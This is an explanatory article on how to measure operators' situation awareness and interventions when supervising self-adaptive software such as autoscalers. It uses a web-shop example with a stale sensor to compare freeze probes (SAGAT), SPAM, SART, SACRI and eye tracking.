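# Situation-awareness and intervention measures for testing explanations of automated adaptation

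## Supervising software that changes itself, and what can be measured

Supervisory control is work in which a person monitors an automated process and steps in when necessary, instead of controlling it by hand. Pilots do this while the autopilot is flying, and so do operators in power plant control rooms. The Wikipedia article *Supervisory control* quotes a stricter definition by the engineer Thomas Sheridan: one or more people program a computer now and then and receive information from it continually, while the computer runs the process through its own control loop. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

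A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration while running. One influential version of the idea came from IBM, which warned in October 2001 that computing systems were becoming too complex for skilled people to install, configure and tune. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that would manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. They expected software to first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and only later act on lower-level decisions itself. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) cites evidence that industry now widely applies the principles of one approach to self-adaptation, in which the software reasons over a model of its own structure.

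Such software will sometimes make a faulty adaptation, which is a change to itself that leaves it worse off than an available alternative, including making no change. One popular remedy is to show the operator an explanation, meaning information about why the system made, or is about to make, a change. (Transparency is the broader design property of showing the operator what automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.) Explanations might help operators catch faulty adaptations, or they might only make operators more trusting. An experiment needs the right measures to distinguish these effects. Human-factors researchers, who study people at work with machines, have built suitable instruments for studying supervisors of aircraft, power plants and vehicles.

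### The loop, and the person on it

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-adaptive system as having two parts. The managed system does the job that users care about, such as serving web pages. The managing system watches the managed system and changes it through a loop with four functions. Monitor collects readings from the system and its environment. Analyse compares them with the goals and, if the system is falling short, evaluates the options for changing it. Plan works out the steps of the best option, and Execute carries them out. All four draw on shared knowledge, such as a model of the system, so the loop is usually called MAPE-K.

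The loop typically runs without human help, and a person who supervises it is "on the loop". *History-Aware Explanations* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) identifies where that person can observe the loop and where they can intervene. They can see raw sensor readings at Monitor, the information behind the current decision at Analyse, and the system's planned actions at Plan. They can intervene at Plan by changing the system's goals, priorities or internal parameters, and at Execute by choosing a particular action against the system's own reasoning. In this design, the full set of override controls becomes available only when the person has the opportunity, willingness and capability to act.

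### A web shop with a stale sensor

Take a web shop that runs on six servers. An automatic scaler adds servers when traffic is heavy and removes them when it is light, aiming for an average load of 60%. The rule in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for a real scaler of this sort, will do for the shop:

$$\text{servers wanted} = \left\lceil \text{servers running} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

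The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. By default, the Kubernetes scaler repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and does nothing if the ratio is within 10% of 1. It is slower to remove capacity than to add it because it uses the highest recommendation from the past five minutes.

Suppose that traffic dips one evening and the sensor reads 40%, then jams and keeps sending that number. Shoppers return, and within five minutes the true load is 85%, but the scaler still receives 40%. It computes 6 × 40/60 = 4 and removes two servers, with the explanation "load is 40%". The true figure would have given 6 × 85/60 = 8.5, which rounds up to nine, so the scaler should have added three servers. The work requires the full capacity of 5.1 servers (6 × 0.85), which is more than the remaining four can handle, so pages slow down and orders start to fail.

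The explanation describes the decision accurately, since the scaler had a reading of 40% and acted on it, but it is badly wrong about the shop. Only Monitor failed. Analyse, Plan and Execute worked correctly on the number they had, so an operator who rechecks the arithmetic will find no error.

More explanation of the same kind would not obviously help. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot horizontal Pod autoscaling*, an operator of a real scaler can see the current load beside its target, a list of recent changes with a reason for each, and logs of how the scaler computed its recommendation. A typical reason, from the console listings in SUSE's *kubectlでHPAをテストする*, a Japanese-language guide to testing the scaler, is "All metrics below target". All of these describe the calculation. A missing reading is at least visible, since the Google Cloud display shows its value as unknown. Kubernetes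 also conservatively counts a unit with no reading as running exactly at target when it considers removing capacity. The shop's stale reading triggers neither safeguard, because it looks like any other number.

Real scalers have failed in related ways. Reddit's scaler once read partly migrated data and terminated many of the site's servers in 16 seconds, according to the company's report, as quoted in an incident list at Brigham Young University. That is too fast for a supervisor to intervene. A scaler can also add too much capacity, as happened in August 2026 at Buildkite, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026) goes through the company's write-up. A scaler requested more capacity, but the new machines took time to arrive, so the load figures did not change and the scaler requested still more. When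 the capacity came online, the rush overwhelmed the internal directory that Buildkite's programs use to find one another. A message giving the scaler's reason would have been accurate in this case too.

People can limit an autoscaler in advance. Kubernetes lets them turn off removals entirely, and Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* gives the example of a cap of ten machines removed in 20 minutes. A cap gives the operator time to respond if it is set sensibly. Buildkite had upper limits that would normally have contained the surge, but its engineers had set them high to avoid running short.

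### What the operator needs to know

Human-factors researchers call the operator's grasp of such a moment situation awareness (SA) and divide it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts. In the shop, this means noticing that the number of running servers has dropped from six to four, that the scaler's reading has stayed at 40% for several minutes, and that the checkout pages are getting slower.

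Level 2 is understanding what the facts mean. Slow pages are inconsistent with a load of 40%, and a load reading that never changes is suspicious in a busy shop. An operator who understands this concludes that the reading is stale and that the removal was a mistake.

Level 3 is projecting what happens next, and here the shop will keep losing servers until it has two. With the reading stuck at 40%, the rule cuts four servers to three, because 4 × 40/60 is 2.67 and rounds up, and then cuts three to two. Given the five-minute delay, these two removals will come about five and ten minutes after the first one. The shop stops at two servers only because 2 × 40/60 is 1.33, which rounds back up to two.

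The explanation provides only one of the level 1 facts, the load the scaler is reading. An operator who has read and believed the message will answer 40% when asked what load the scaler is reading, which is right, and also when asked how busy the servers are, which is wrong. An experimenter who asks only about the scaler would conclude that the explanation had improved awareness.

### From noticing to checking

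If the operator is aware of the problem but does not act, the shop still has four servers. To fix it, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what, decide whether to object, act, and check that the action worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI systems as a very similar loop, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and return to monitoring. Its criterion for effective oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. That is the right final test, but it does not show where an operator failed, so each step also needs its own measure.

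| Link | In the web shop | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator spots that something is wrong after the removal | Failure injection, with detection latency |
| Understand | The operator works out that the reading is stale | Freeze probes |
| Decide | The operator objects to the removal or lets it stand | Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) |
| Act | The operator restores capacity and stops further removals | Intervention quality |
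| Check | The operator confirms that pages recover and the fix holds | Intervention quality up to recovery, with a log of what the operator looked at after acting |

Failure injection means introducing a known fault, such as the jammed sensor, during a trial to see whether and how the operator responds. Detection latency is the time between the fault becoming observable and the operator showing they have noticed it. A freeze probe is a question about the current situation that the experimenter asks after stopping the simulation and hiding its displays. The standard method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Sensitivity is how well an operator tells faulty adaptations from sound ones, regardless of how readily they object in general. The criterion is how much evidence they need before objecting, so an operator with a higher criterion lets more adaptations through.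 Intervention quality is how much the operator's action reduces the harm of a fault, with needless interventions counted against it.

Each link can fail on its own. Judoscale's *Post-mortem* describes how the company's automatic scaling service went 12 hours without scaling anyone up. Judoscale had an on-call developer and a long list of alerts, but the failure went unnoticed because every job was running and the metrics data looked as expected. Noticing is even harder for an operator who is out of the loop, meaning one who has lost track of the automated process and is slow to take over. In the web shop, an operator might notice the slow pages at once but blame the payment provider. Another might suspect the sensor but leave the scaler alone because it has been right all month.

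An obvious intervention can also fail. If the shop's operator adds the two servers back by hand, the scaler will remove them again at its next 15-second pass, because it still has the 40% reading and none of its recommendations from the past five minutes is above four. An operator who does not check afterwards will believe the problem is solved. To keep the servers, the operator has to switch off removals or repair the sensor first. Engineers at Buildkite left the scaler's change in place. They paused new deployments and gave the overloaded directory more copies and more memory, and service recovered 32 minutes after the deployment that started the trouble.

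### Why a trust rating measures none of this

Much of the writing on self-adaptive systems treats trust as the aim of explanation. Kephart and Chess wanted human-factors researchers to find ways to "help humans build trust" in such systems. Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues argue in *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* that a system whose behaviour is hard to predict must win its customers' confidence by explaining itself. The research project behind RTG CAUSE's *Self-Explaining Adaptive Software* instead aims for operators to understand the reasons for an adaptation and its effects well enough to predict performance and intervene where necessary. An explanation could serve both aims, but evidence that it achieves one does not show that it achieves the other.

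A trust rating usually records, on a scale, how much the operator trusts the system. Two operators of the web shop might both go from 4 to 6 out of 7 after a month of explanations. One regularly compares each explanation with the shop's order counts, catches the stale reading, and trusts the scaler more because its decisions are now easy to verify. The other finds the messages clear and sensible, stops looking at anything else, and misses the stale reading, so the shop stops working. A third operator might catch the stale reading and reasonably trust the scaler less afterwards. Trust can therefore rise or fall whether or not the operator catches the fault.

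Sheridan's list of the components of trust in a machine suggests how this could happen. It includes reliability and robustness, but also familiarity, understandability and whether the machine makes its intentions clear. The explanation "Load is 40%" is easy to understand, gives the reason for the change and becomes familiar with repetition, even when the sensor is broken.

Trust still matters, because an operator with too little of it will override sound adaptations or turn the scaler off. The most demanding kind of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe involves relying on the system when it works as well as intervening when it errs. A trust rating might therefore help explain why an operator let a fault through. But to judge whether the trust was deserved, an experimenter has to know which adaptations were faulty and what the operator did about each one, and these are the detection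 and intervention data that the rating was supposed to replace. Gaube and colleagues also warn that explainability and transparency "do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention".

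## Freezing the task to ask what the operator knows

*Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) presented the standard freeze-probe method at an aerospace conference. Endsley's chapter in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) gives the procedure in detail, drawing mostly on her work with fighter pilots in simulators. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes SAGAT as the most common measure of situation awareness and the one with the most validation evidence.

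### From the operator's goals to a list of queries

Before writing any questions, the experimenter has to work out what the operator needs to know. Salmon and colleagues treat this requirements analysis as the first step in any assessment of situation awareness. It combines unstructured interviews with experts, questionnaires and a goal-directed task analysis, which breaks the operator's goals into subgoals, then into the decisions each subgoal involves, and then into the facts each decision depends on.

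In the web shop, the overall goal is to keep pages fast without paying for idle servers. One subgoal is to keep the number of servers in line with traffic, which includes deciding whether to let the scaler's latest change stand. To decide, the operator needs to know how many servers are running and how quickly pages are loading (level 1), whether the servers can carry the current traffic (level 2), and what will happen to the shop and its servers over the next few minutes (level 3). Each of these needs becomes a query. The analysis does not depend on how the explanation is worded, because the operator would need the same facts without one.

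Some of this work already exists for established fields. *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a SAGAT manual from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), includes a database of queries for areas such as aviation, driving and health care. Collier and Follesø had less existing material to draw on when they adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms. Their chapter in Garland and Endsley describes how operators and process experts from the Loviisa plant in Finland helped them choose 35 plant readings. For each reading, the researchers asked how it had changed recently, how it compared with normal, and how it would develop over the next few minutes. Operators answered with a direction, such as "increase" or "same", instead of a number.

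A query is only fair if a careful operator could have found the answer. Charles Billings, in the same volume, credits Richard Pew with distinguishing ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly, from attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could achieve with the information available. When the shop's sensor jams, the screen no longer shows the true load, so nobody could answer a query that required the exact figure. But an operator can still tell from the slow pages and the order counts that the servers are overloaded. The reading itself also contains a clue. When the scaler removes two of six servers, the other four take over their work, so a true reading of 40% should rise to 60%. If it stays at 40%, either traffic happened to fall by a third at that moment or the sensor is wrong.

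### Eight queries for the web shop

Suppose the experimenter plans two freezes, each two minutes after the scaler cuts the shop from six servers to four and gives the explanation "load is 40%". In the sound case, traffic had fallen, and the four remaining servers are running at a comfortable 60%. In the faulty case, the sensor had jammed and shoppers had come back, so the four servers cannot keep up.

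| Query | About | Level | Sound case | Faulty case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many servers are running? | World | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2. Are checkout pages faster, slower or about the same as five minutes ago? | World | 1 | About the same | Slower |
| 3. How much of their capacity are the servers using now: under 50%, 50–80% or over 80%? | World | 2 | 50–80% | Over 80% |
| 4. If traffic holds steady and nobody acts, will checkout pages in five minutes be faster, slower or about the same as now? | World | 3 | About the same | Slower |
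| 5. What load did the scaler act on when it last removed servers? | Software's belief | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 6. From its latest reading, how many servers does the scaler calculate that the shop needs? | Software's belief | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7. If traffic holds steady and nobody acts, how many servers will be running in ten minutes? | Software's next move | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 8. If you added two servers by hand now, what would the scaler do in the next minute? | Software's next move | 3 | Remove both | Remove both |

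"Belief" means the data the scaler uses. It needs its own queries because this fault is a mismatch between those data and the state of the shop. At the faulty freeze, an operator who answers "over 80%" to query 3 and "40%" to query 5 knows both the state of the shop and the scaler's reading. One who answers "under 50%" and "40%" has mistaken the scaler's reading for the state of the shop. An operator who gets query 3 right but can't answer query 5 knows that the shop is in trouble but may look for the cause in the wrong place.

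The table leaves out the most obvious question, whether the scaler's reading is wrong, because asking it would create the suspicion that the experimenter is trying to detect. Comparing the answers to queries 3 and 5 gives much of the same information without the hint, as long as both queries appear in the same freeze. However, the comparison cannot show that the operator has noticed the contradiction, because people can know two facts without connecting them.

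Query 8 has the same answer in both cases, but it still tests whether the operator knows that servers added by hand will not last.

### Choosing the moment and hiding the screens

Endsley's chapter recommends freezing the task at random times, because participants in earlier studies could predict and prepare for freezes that always came at a particular time or with a particular event. As a rule of thumb, she avoids freezes in the first three to five minutes of a trial, so that the operator can build up a picture of the situation, and keeps them at least a minute apart.

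In a study of faulty adaptations, most randomly timed freezes would fall when nothing is wrong, so the experimenter has to place some shortly after a fault. But if freezes follow every fault and nothing else, operators can infer from a freeze that a fault has occurred. One way to avoid this is to schedule freezes after removals that were sound as well, as in the table, and to add others at random.

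The groups with and without explanations should have the same freeze schedule, because scores depend on when the freeze happens. In one of the studies that Collier and Follesø describe, scores fell significantly just after a disturbance began in the simulated plant. A group with more freezes soon after faults could score worse for that reason alone.

Every display goes dark during a freeze. In the web shop, this has to include the explanation, the log of recent changes and any dashboard on the operator's phone. An operator who can still see "load is 40%" can read the answer instead of recalling it. The operator answers queries for a fixed time, without talking to colleagues, and then the simulation resumes even if queries remain. Endsley encourages guessing, because people also rely on experience and default assumptions when they make real decisions. She allows three to five practice freezes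 beforehand so that participants get used to the procedure and understand the questions.

A freeze is often too short for the full set of queries, so a computer can draw a random selection each time. Asking only the queries that matter most at that moment would hint to operators where to look when the simulation resumes. An experimenter who needs certain queries every time, such as 3 and 5 here, can fix those and draw the rest at random. Endsley insists on including random queries because people shift their attention towards what they expect to be asked about, and an apparent gain on one topic may come at the expense of another.

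### Scoring each query against the simulator's record

The simulator stores the true state of the shop at each freeze, and the experimenter marks each answer right or wrong against that record. Numerical answers count as right if they fall within a tolerance band. Endsley gives the example of accepting a pilot's estimate of ground speed within 10 miles per hour of the true value. For the shop, the experimenter might accept anything from 35% to 45% on query 5, and count checkout times within 10% of each other as "about the same". The band should cover errors too small to change what the operator would do, and the experimenter should set it before seeing any answers.

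The stored record does not contain the answer to every query about meaning or the future. Endsley gets the missing answers from an experienced observer who has access to all the information. When the software is simulated, the experimenter can answer queries 4 and 7 more exactly by running a copy of the shop forward from the freeze with nobody intervening.

A query that the operator skips counts as wrong. A query that did not come up in that freeze does not count at all. The score for each query in each condition is therefore

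$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers to the query}}{\text{times the query came up}}$$

Endsley has found that 30 to 60 answers per query in each condition are enough when every participant works under all the conditions. If each freeze has time for four of the eight queries and the computer draws them evenly, 40 answers per query require 80 freezes per condition, or about 27 sessions with three freezes each. With 40 independent answers per condition and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is still about 22 percentage points, so a real improvement of 15 points could easily go undetected.

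Right-or-wrong answers also violate the assumptions of ordinary analysis of variance, the usual test for comparing averages across conditions. Endsley suggests transforming the scores first or using tests made for binary data, such as chi-square or Cochran's Q. A logistic regression that allows for differences between operators would also work, and it would account for several answers coming from the same person.

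The experimenter should report accuracy for each query separately, or at least for each combination of level and subject, because a single awareness score can hide the result that matters. Suppose that operators without explanations get query 5 right 45% of the time, query 3 right 60% of the time and each of the others right 50% of the time. With explanations, accuracy on query 5 rises to 95% and accuracy on query 3 falls to 40%, while the rest stay the same. The average over the eight queries rises from about 51% to 54%, even though operators have become worse at judging how busy the servers are, which is what they needed to know to catch the fault. Averages for each level are better but can still mix queries about the world with queries about the software's belief, since queries 1 and 5 are both at level 1.

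Losses of this kind are plausible, because extra text takes attention. Collier and Follesø stopped and restarted a text list of alarms while a graphical overview stayed available. This made little difference across all six participants. But among the three with the best qualifications and experience, the average score fell from 0.81 to 0.62 when the list started updating again (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers suspected that the list and the overview together were too much to take in. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from three people and there was no matching change when the list stopped.

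### When the explanation contains the answer

In the example above, most of the distortion in the total score comes from query 5, which an operator can answer by remembering one line of the explanation. A higher score may therefore show only that the operator read the message.

The operator needs to know what reading the scaler is using, so an explanation that supplies it seems to improve their awareness in a relevant way, and dropping query 5 would hide that benefit. But the gain on query 5 is not evidence that the operator understands the situation better. The query is useful as a check that people read the explanation, and the experimenter can report it as that, separately from queries that the message does not answer.

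The experimenter can find the leaks in advance by showing the explanations to people who have never seen the shop's screens and having them answer the queries. If they do better than chance on a query, the text reveals the answer. This test catches leaks that are easy to miss. For example, the message "load is 40%, reducing from six servers to four" answers query 1 as well as query 5, and adding "two more removals expected" nearly answers query 7.

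Matching the sound and faulty cases is another safeguard. The explanation is the same in both, so an operator who relies on it alone has no basis for answering differently at the two freezes. Five of the eight queries (2, 3, 4, 6 and 7) have different correct answers in the two cases, so that operator will average at most 50% on them across the pair. An operator who scores higher must have used something other than the message. On query 3, an operator who repeats the 40% from the message is wrong both times, and one who does the arithmetic and gets 60% is right only when the removal was sound.

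The wording of a query can also help. A query about a consequence, such as query 4 on how fast the pages will be in five minutes, usually requires the operator to combine the message with other information. An explanation that includes a forecast removes this requirement, so the experimenter has to repeat the check whenever the explanation changes.

Even a query that passes these checks can favour one group if only that group has the facts needed to answer it. If the scaler's reading appears only in the explanation, operators without explanations cannot answer query 5 and will struggle with query 6. The comparison then shows only that people know more when they have more information. If both groups have the reading on a dashboard and only one also has the explanation, a difference in scores is better evidence of the value of explaining. The right comparison depends on the decision being made.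 A company choosing between an explanation and an empty screen may only want to know which works better, whatever the reason.

### Whether a freeze disturbs the work

Stopping a task to ask about it might change how people do it. Sarter and Woods, quoted in the guide *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, warned in 1995 that halting the simulation and prompting the pilot is "likely to disturb the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". In the same year, Endsley reported two experiments in the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that the method neither disturbs normal behaviour nor runs into the limits of memory. Her chapter in Garland and Endsley reports that as many as three stops in a 15-minute trial did not harm performance, and that participants could still answer after five or six minutes of a freeze. Whether SAGAT tests memory more than awareness is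 a separate dispute.

Those experiments left open the possibility that pilots fly differently because they expect to be questioned. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who averaged about 2,800 hours of military flying. In a simulator, each pilot flew a single aircraft into enemy territory against four computer-controlled opponents, trying to shoot them down and survive. Each flew five trials in each of three conditions, in random order, for 90 trials altogether. In one condition, Endsley told the pilots that she would measure only their performance. In the other two, she told them that the simulation might stop, and in one of these it stopped once, at a random point, for two minutes.

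Neither the stop nor expecting one significantly affected the pilots' performance. The number of aircraft they shot down was almost identical across the conditions (F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = 0.861). They lost their own aircraft slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but this difference could easily be chance (F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = 0.223). The pilots also said afterwards that knowing whether to expect a stop did not matter to them.

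This is decent evidence that freezes do not badly disrupt a skilled pilot, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. If the 90 trials count as independent, as they did in Endsley's analysis, an experiment of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.8 standard deviations between the highest and lowest conditions, with the third halfway between. That is a large effect, and the experiment could well have missed a smaller one. The design also could not detect a lasting change, because the same six pilots flew in all three conditions. A pilot who learned from one freeze what the experimenter would ask about could keep watching those things on later trials, including those with no freeze to expect, which would shift the results in all three conditions together.

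The result may not fully apply to supervisors. A fighter pilot in combat is already busy gathering information, so a few questions are unlikely to change where they look. Someone who has watched an autoscaler work correctly for an hour has far more attention to spare and may have stopped checking anything. A query about page speed could prompt that person to check the dashboard again.

### Questions that change the operator

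Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), working in Delft, set out to use this effect in *Situation Awareness Prompts*. They turned the kind of question that experimenters use to measure awareness into a tool for keeping air traffic controllers engaged. Four staff members and four students, all familiar with the simplified simulator, watched a fully automated system direct aircraft. A yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar screen at regular intervals, and participants had 30 seconds to answer. After either 7 or 29 minutes of automated control, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped, and the participant had to direct the aircraft by hand.

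Every participant answered two sets of questions. The lower set covered perception and comprehension, for example whether a particular aircraft was a heavy one. The higher set covered comprehension and projection, for example whether one aircraft would need to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. Participants rated their workload from 0 to 100 every two minutes.

Workload rose sharply when the automation failed, but less so after the higher-level questions. The difference was significant at the eight-minute rating, the first after the failure (F(1, 7) = 6.784, p = 0.035), and the benefit appeared greatest after the long spell of supervision. The type of question had no significant effect on how well participants then controlled the traffic, as measured by the distance between aircraft, the time that collision alerts were active and the number of commands. Kim and colleagues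 suggest that the questions may have increased knowledge and engagement without giving participants practice in manual control.

The experiment had only eight participants, and all of them answered questions throughout, so it cannot show that being asked is better than not being asked. Its questions also probably had a stronger effect on participants than SAGAT's would. The radar stayed visible, so participants could look up the answers, and a running count showed them how many they had got right. An alarm announced the failure, so the experiment did not test whether questions help anyone notice one. It does show that the content of awareness questions can change how demanding a takeover feels, which Endsley's measures of kills and losses would not have revealed.

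Asking questions during a task can also disrupt it. Cummings sent operators queries about awareness and workload by instant message while they controlled simulated Tomahawk missiles. Some operators fixated on the messages instead of the missiles, and the mission suffered, even though the method had seemed unobtrusive because the navy already used chat on its ships. A freeze avoids that particular problem by stopping the main task while the operator answers.

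Freezing the task does not stop the operator from thinking about the questions afterwards. In the web shop, an operator might read "load is 40%" and move on. Two minutes after the faulty removal, the screens go dark and query 3, on how busy the servers are, appears. The operator answers "under 50%", then wonders why anyone would ask. When the screens return, they look at the order counts and find the fault within seconds. The log shows a quick detection, but the operator might never have looked without the query. The query has therefore acted as a treatment, like the explanation the experiment was meant to test.

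Giving both groups the same queries does not necessarily solve this. Suppose that, in ordinary work, operators catch 40% of faults without explanations and 60% with them. If the queries remind everyone to check the shop itself, both groups might catch 75%, and the trial would show no benefit from an explanation that raises detection by 20 percentage points in practice. The queries could also hide harm. If an explanation makes operators complacent, the queries may make them attentive again during the trial, but there will be no queries once the system is in use.

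Endsley's chapter recommends, as a precaution, running half of the trials without freezes when an experiment also measures performance. Experiments that test explanations of faulty adaptations should require this. The trials with freezes provide the knowledge scores, and the trials without them show how often and how quickly operators catch faults unprompted. The trials without freezes should come first or use different operators, because operators who have already answered the queries know what the experimenter cares about.

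## Measuring awareness without a freeze, and how well awareness scores predict performance

De Winter and colleagues, who favour tracking operators' eyes, list six problems that they think all freeze-probe methods share:

1. Operators answer from memory, which fades and favours whatever was recent or familiar. In an experiment by Gugerty, participants lost information during the 14 seconds they took to report it.
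2. After a freeze, operators have to pick the task up again, and they may not carry on as they would have without the interruption.
3. Answering questions in front of a blank screen is a different activity from supervising, so the answers reflect awareness only indirectly.
4. Only conscious knowledge earns marks, although skilled people respond to many cues without thinking about them, as experienced drivers do when they change gear.
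5. Freezes come minutes apart, and awareness can rise and fall in between.
6. Blank screens remove the things that operators rely on instead of remembering.

The last problem matters most for explanations. Walker and colleagues compared teams that planned a task by voice alone, with video or over a data link, and found that SAGAT scores fell as the medium became richer. People with more information in front of them had less to remember, so a designer who trusted the scores would have chosen voice alone. Similarly, an operator in the web shop who knows the scaler's reading is always on the screen has little reason to memorise it.

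Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, uses evidence from 243 studies to answer the complaints about memory and interruption. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) summarise her findings in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews. SAGAT scores showed no relationship with working memory, and none of the 11 studies that checked found that freezes harmed performance or raised workload. These findings are a reasonable answer to the claim that SAGAT is mainly a memory test. They don't settle whether the questions change what operators know, which Moens and colleagues consider still open, and they mostly don't address the sixth problem.

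### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays on. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the computer times the answer. Accuracy is also scored, but response time is more informative. An operator who already knows the answer gives it at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track takes longest because they have to search. Unlike SAGAT, SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find a fact.

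A SPAM question can change the operator's awareness by prompting them to check the shop immediately, whereas a freeze can prompt a check only once the screens return. For example, an operator who believed the message "load is 40%" might look at the order counts and correctly answer, after 15 seconds, that the servers are overloaded. The slow answer rightly indicates poor awareness, but the operator has now found the fault because of the question.

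Endsley found problems with intrusiveness in 40% of the SPAM studies she examined. Moens and colleagues give the count as six of 15, so the percentage is rough, and they also mention a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT. Response times can also mislead, because busy or careful operators answer slowly whatever they know. Operators who can postpone a question tend to wait for a quiet moment, so the experimenter learns least about busy moments, when awareness is most likely to slip.

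### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no questions about the shop at all. After a trial, operators rate ten general features of their experience, usually from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, set out the three groups into which the ratings fall. Demand (D) covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply (S) covers the operator's arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity. Understanding (U) covers the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The score is

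$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

If the experimenter adds up the ratings in each group, the result can range from −14 to 46. The formula does not take into account the true state of the system.

After the faulty removal, an operator who missed the fault can score well above one who noticed it. Suppose one operator believed the message and saw a quiet evening with clear information. They report a demand of 6, a supply of 18 and an understanding of 18, for a score of 30. Another operator noticed that the reading never moved, so the situation looked unstable to them and the information poor. They report a demand of 15, a supply of 20 and an understanding of 12, for a score of 17.

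More honest ratings would not fix this, because people cannot report missing something they are unaware of. The first operator, for example, has no reason to rate their understanding lower. A fluent explanation could make the problem worse by raising the ratings for information quality and familiarity without helping anyone see the fault.

Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores. They report Endsley's interpretation that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload, and add that people may rate their awareness higher after a trial that went well. One exception is Wattearachchi and colleagues' experiment, in which 31 people guided a simulated robot swarm around hazards and their SAGAT scores correlated with their SART scores. The participants also had to mark the hazards themselves, so they may have had a better idea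 of how they were doing than someone watching a scaler.

Researchers still use SART as their only measure of awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor simulated cars and drones using screens, a vibrating vest or both. Participants gave higher SART ratings with the vest alone than with the screens alone. The vest signalled where each hazard was, so they may actually have been more aware of the hazards, but the ratings cannot show whether they were. Wang and colleagues also cite an analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators in which Demand and Supply grouped with workload but Understanding did not, so they report the three parts separately as well as the total.

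Experimenters can still learn something about explanations from SART if they also score accuracy. Ratings that rise while accuracy stays flat suggest overconfidence.

### Scoring answers as detections

The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI) is the version of SAGAT that Collier and Follesø used for nuclear plants. It still freezes the simulation, so it has all six problems. Its scoring is different and draws on signal detection, the method behind d′.

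SACRI asks whether plant readings have drifted. Reporting a real drift is a hit, and reporting a drift in a steady reading is a false alarm. One standard index that combines the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, when *H* is at least as large as *F*, is

$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(H-F)(1+H-F)}{4H(1-F)}$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 readings have drifted. An operator who answers "same" every time gets 90% right without looking at the readings. A second operator reports 8 of the 10 drifts but also 18 drifts that did not happen, and gets 80% right. A′ ranks the two much more fairly. The first operator scores 0.5, which is chance level and is assigned by convention here, and the second scores 0.5 + (0.6 × 1.6)/(4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.88.

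SACRI would need adapting for the web shop, because the jammed sensor's reading does not drift. An operator who answered "same" about it would get full credit while missing the fault, so the experimenter would also have to ask about page speed and order counts. The evidence for SACRI is also limited, because Moens and colleagues report only four studies, and it picked up the expected differences in three of them.

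### Watching where operators look

Eye tracking runs continuously and doesn't require the operator to answer questions. De Winter and colleagues propose comparing gaze with the state of the task. The experimenter defines what deserves attention at each moment, and the score is the share of those things that the operator looked at in time.

In a test of this idea, 86 university students watched six dials with randomly moving pointers in seven 90-second videos and had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. Their gaze score was the share of crossings for which they looked at the right dial within half a second of the crossing. After each video the screen went blank, and they drew on paper where they thought the pointers were.

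The correlation between students' gaze scores and the share of crossings they caught was *r* = 0.78 (*r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship). For the freeze scores, it was 0.20. For single crossings, the correlation between looking and pressing was 0.31.

This comparison favors gaze as a measure. Looking at a dial is nearly part of the task of catching its crossing, and the two scores used the same one-second window. The pointers moved at random, so participants had little to understand or project and no reason to remember where they were.

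The freeze scores were also very noisy. Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, defines reliability as the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences rather than random error. The students averaged 57.7% on 42 two-way answers, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. If the answers were independent and equally hard, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, which puts the reliability at about 0.2. The expected correlation between such a score and any other measure is not much above 0.46, the square root of the score's reliability. Without the noise, the correlation of 0.20 might have been around 0.4, still well short of 0.78.

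For the web shop, a useful gaze score would be the share of removals after which the operator looks at page speed or order counts within two minutes. If explanations lowered that share, operators would be relying on them in place of the check that catches a stale reading. No other instrument here measures this as directly.

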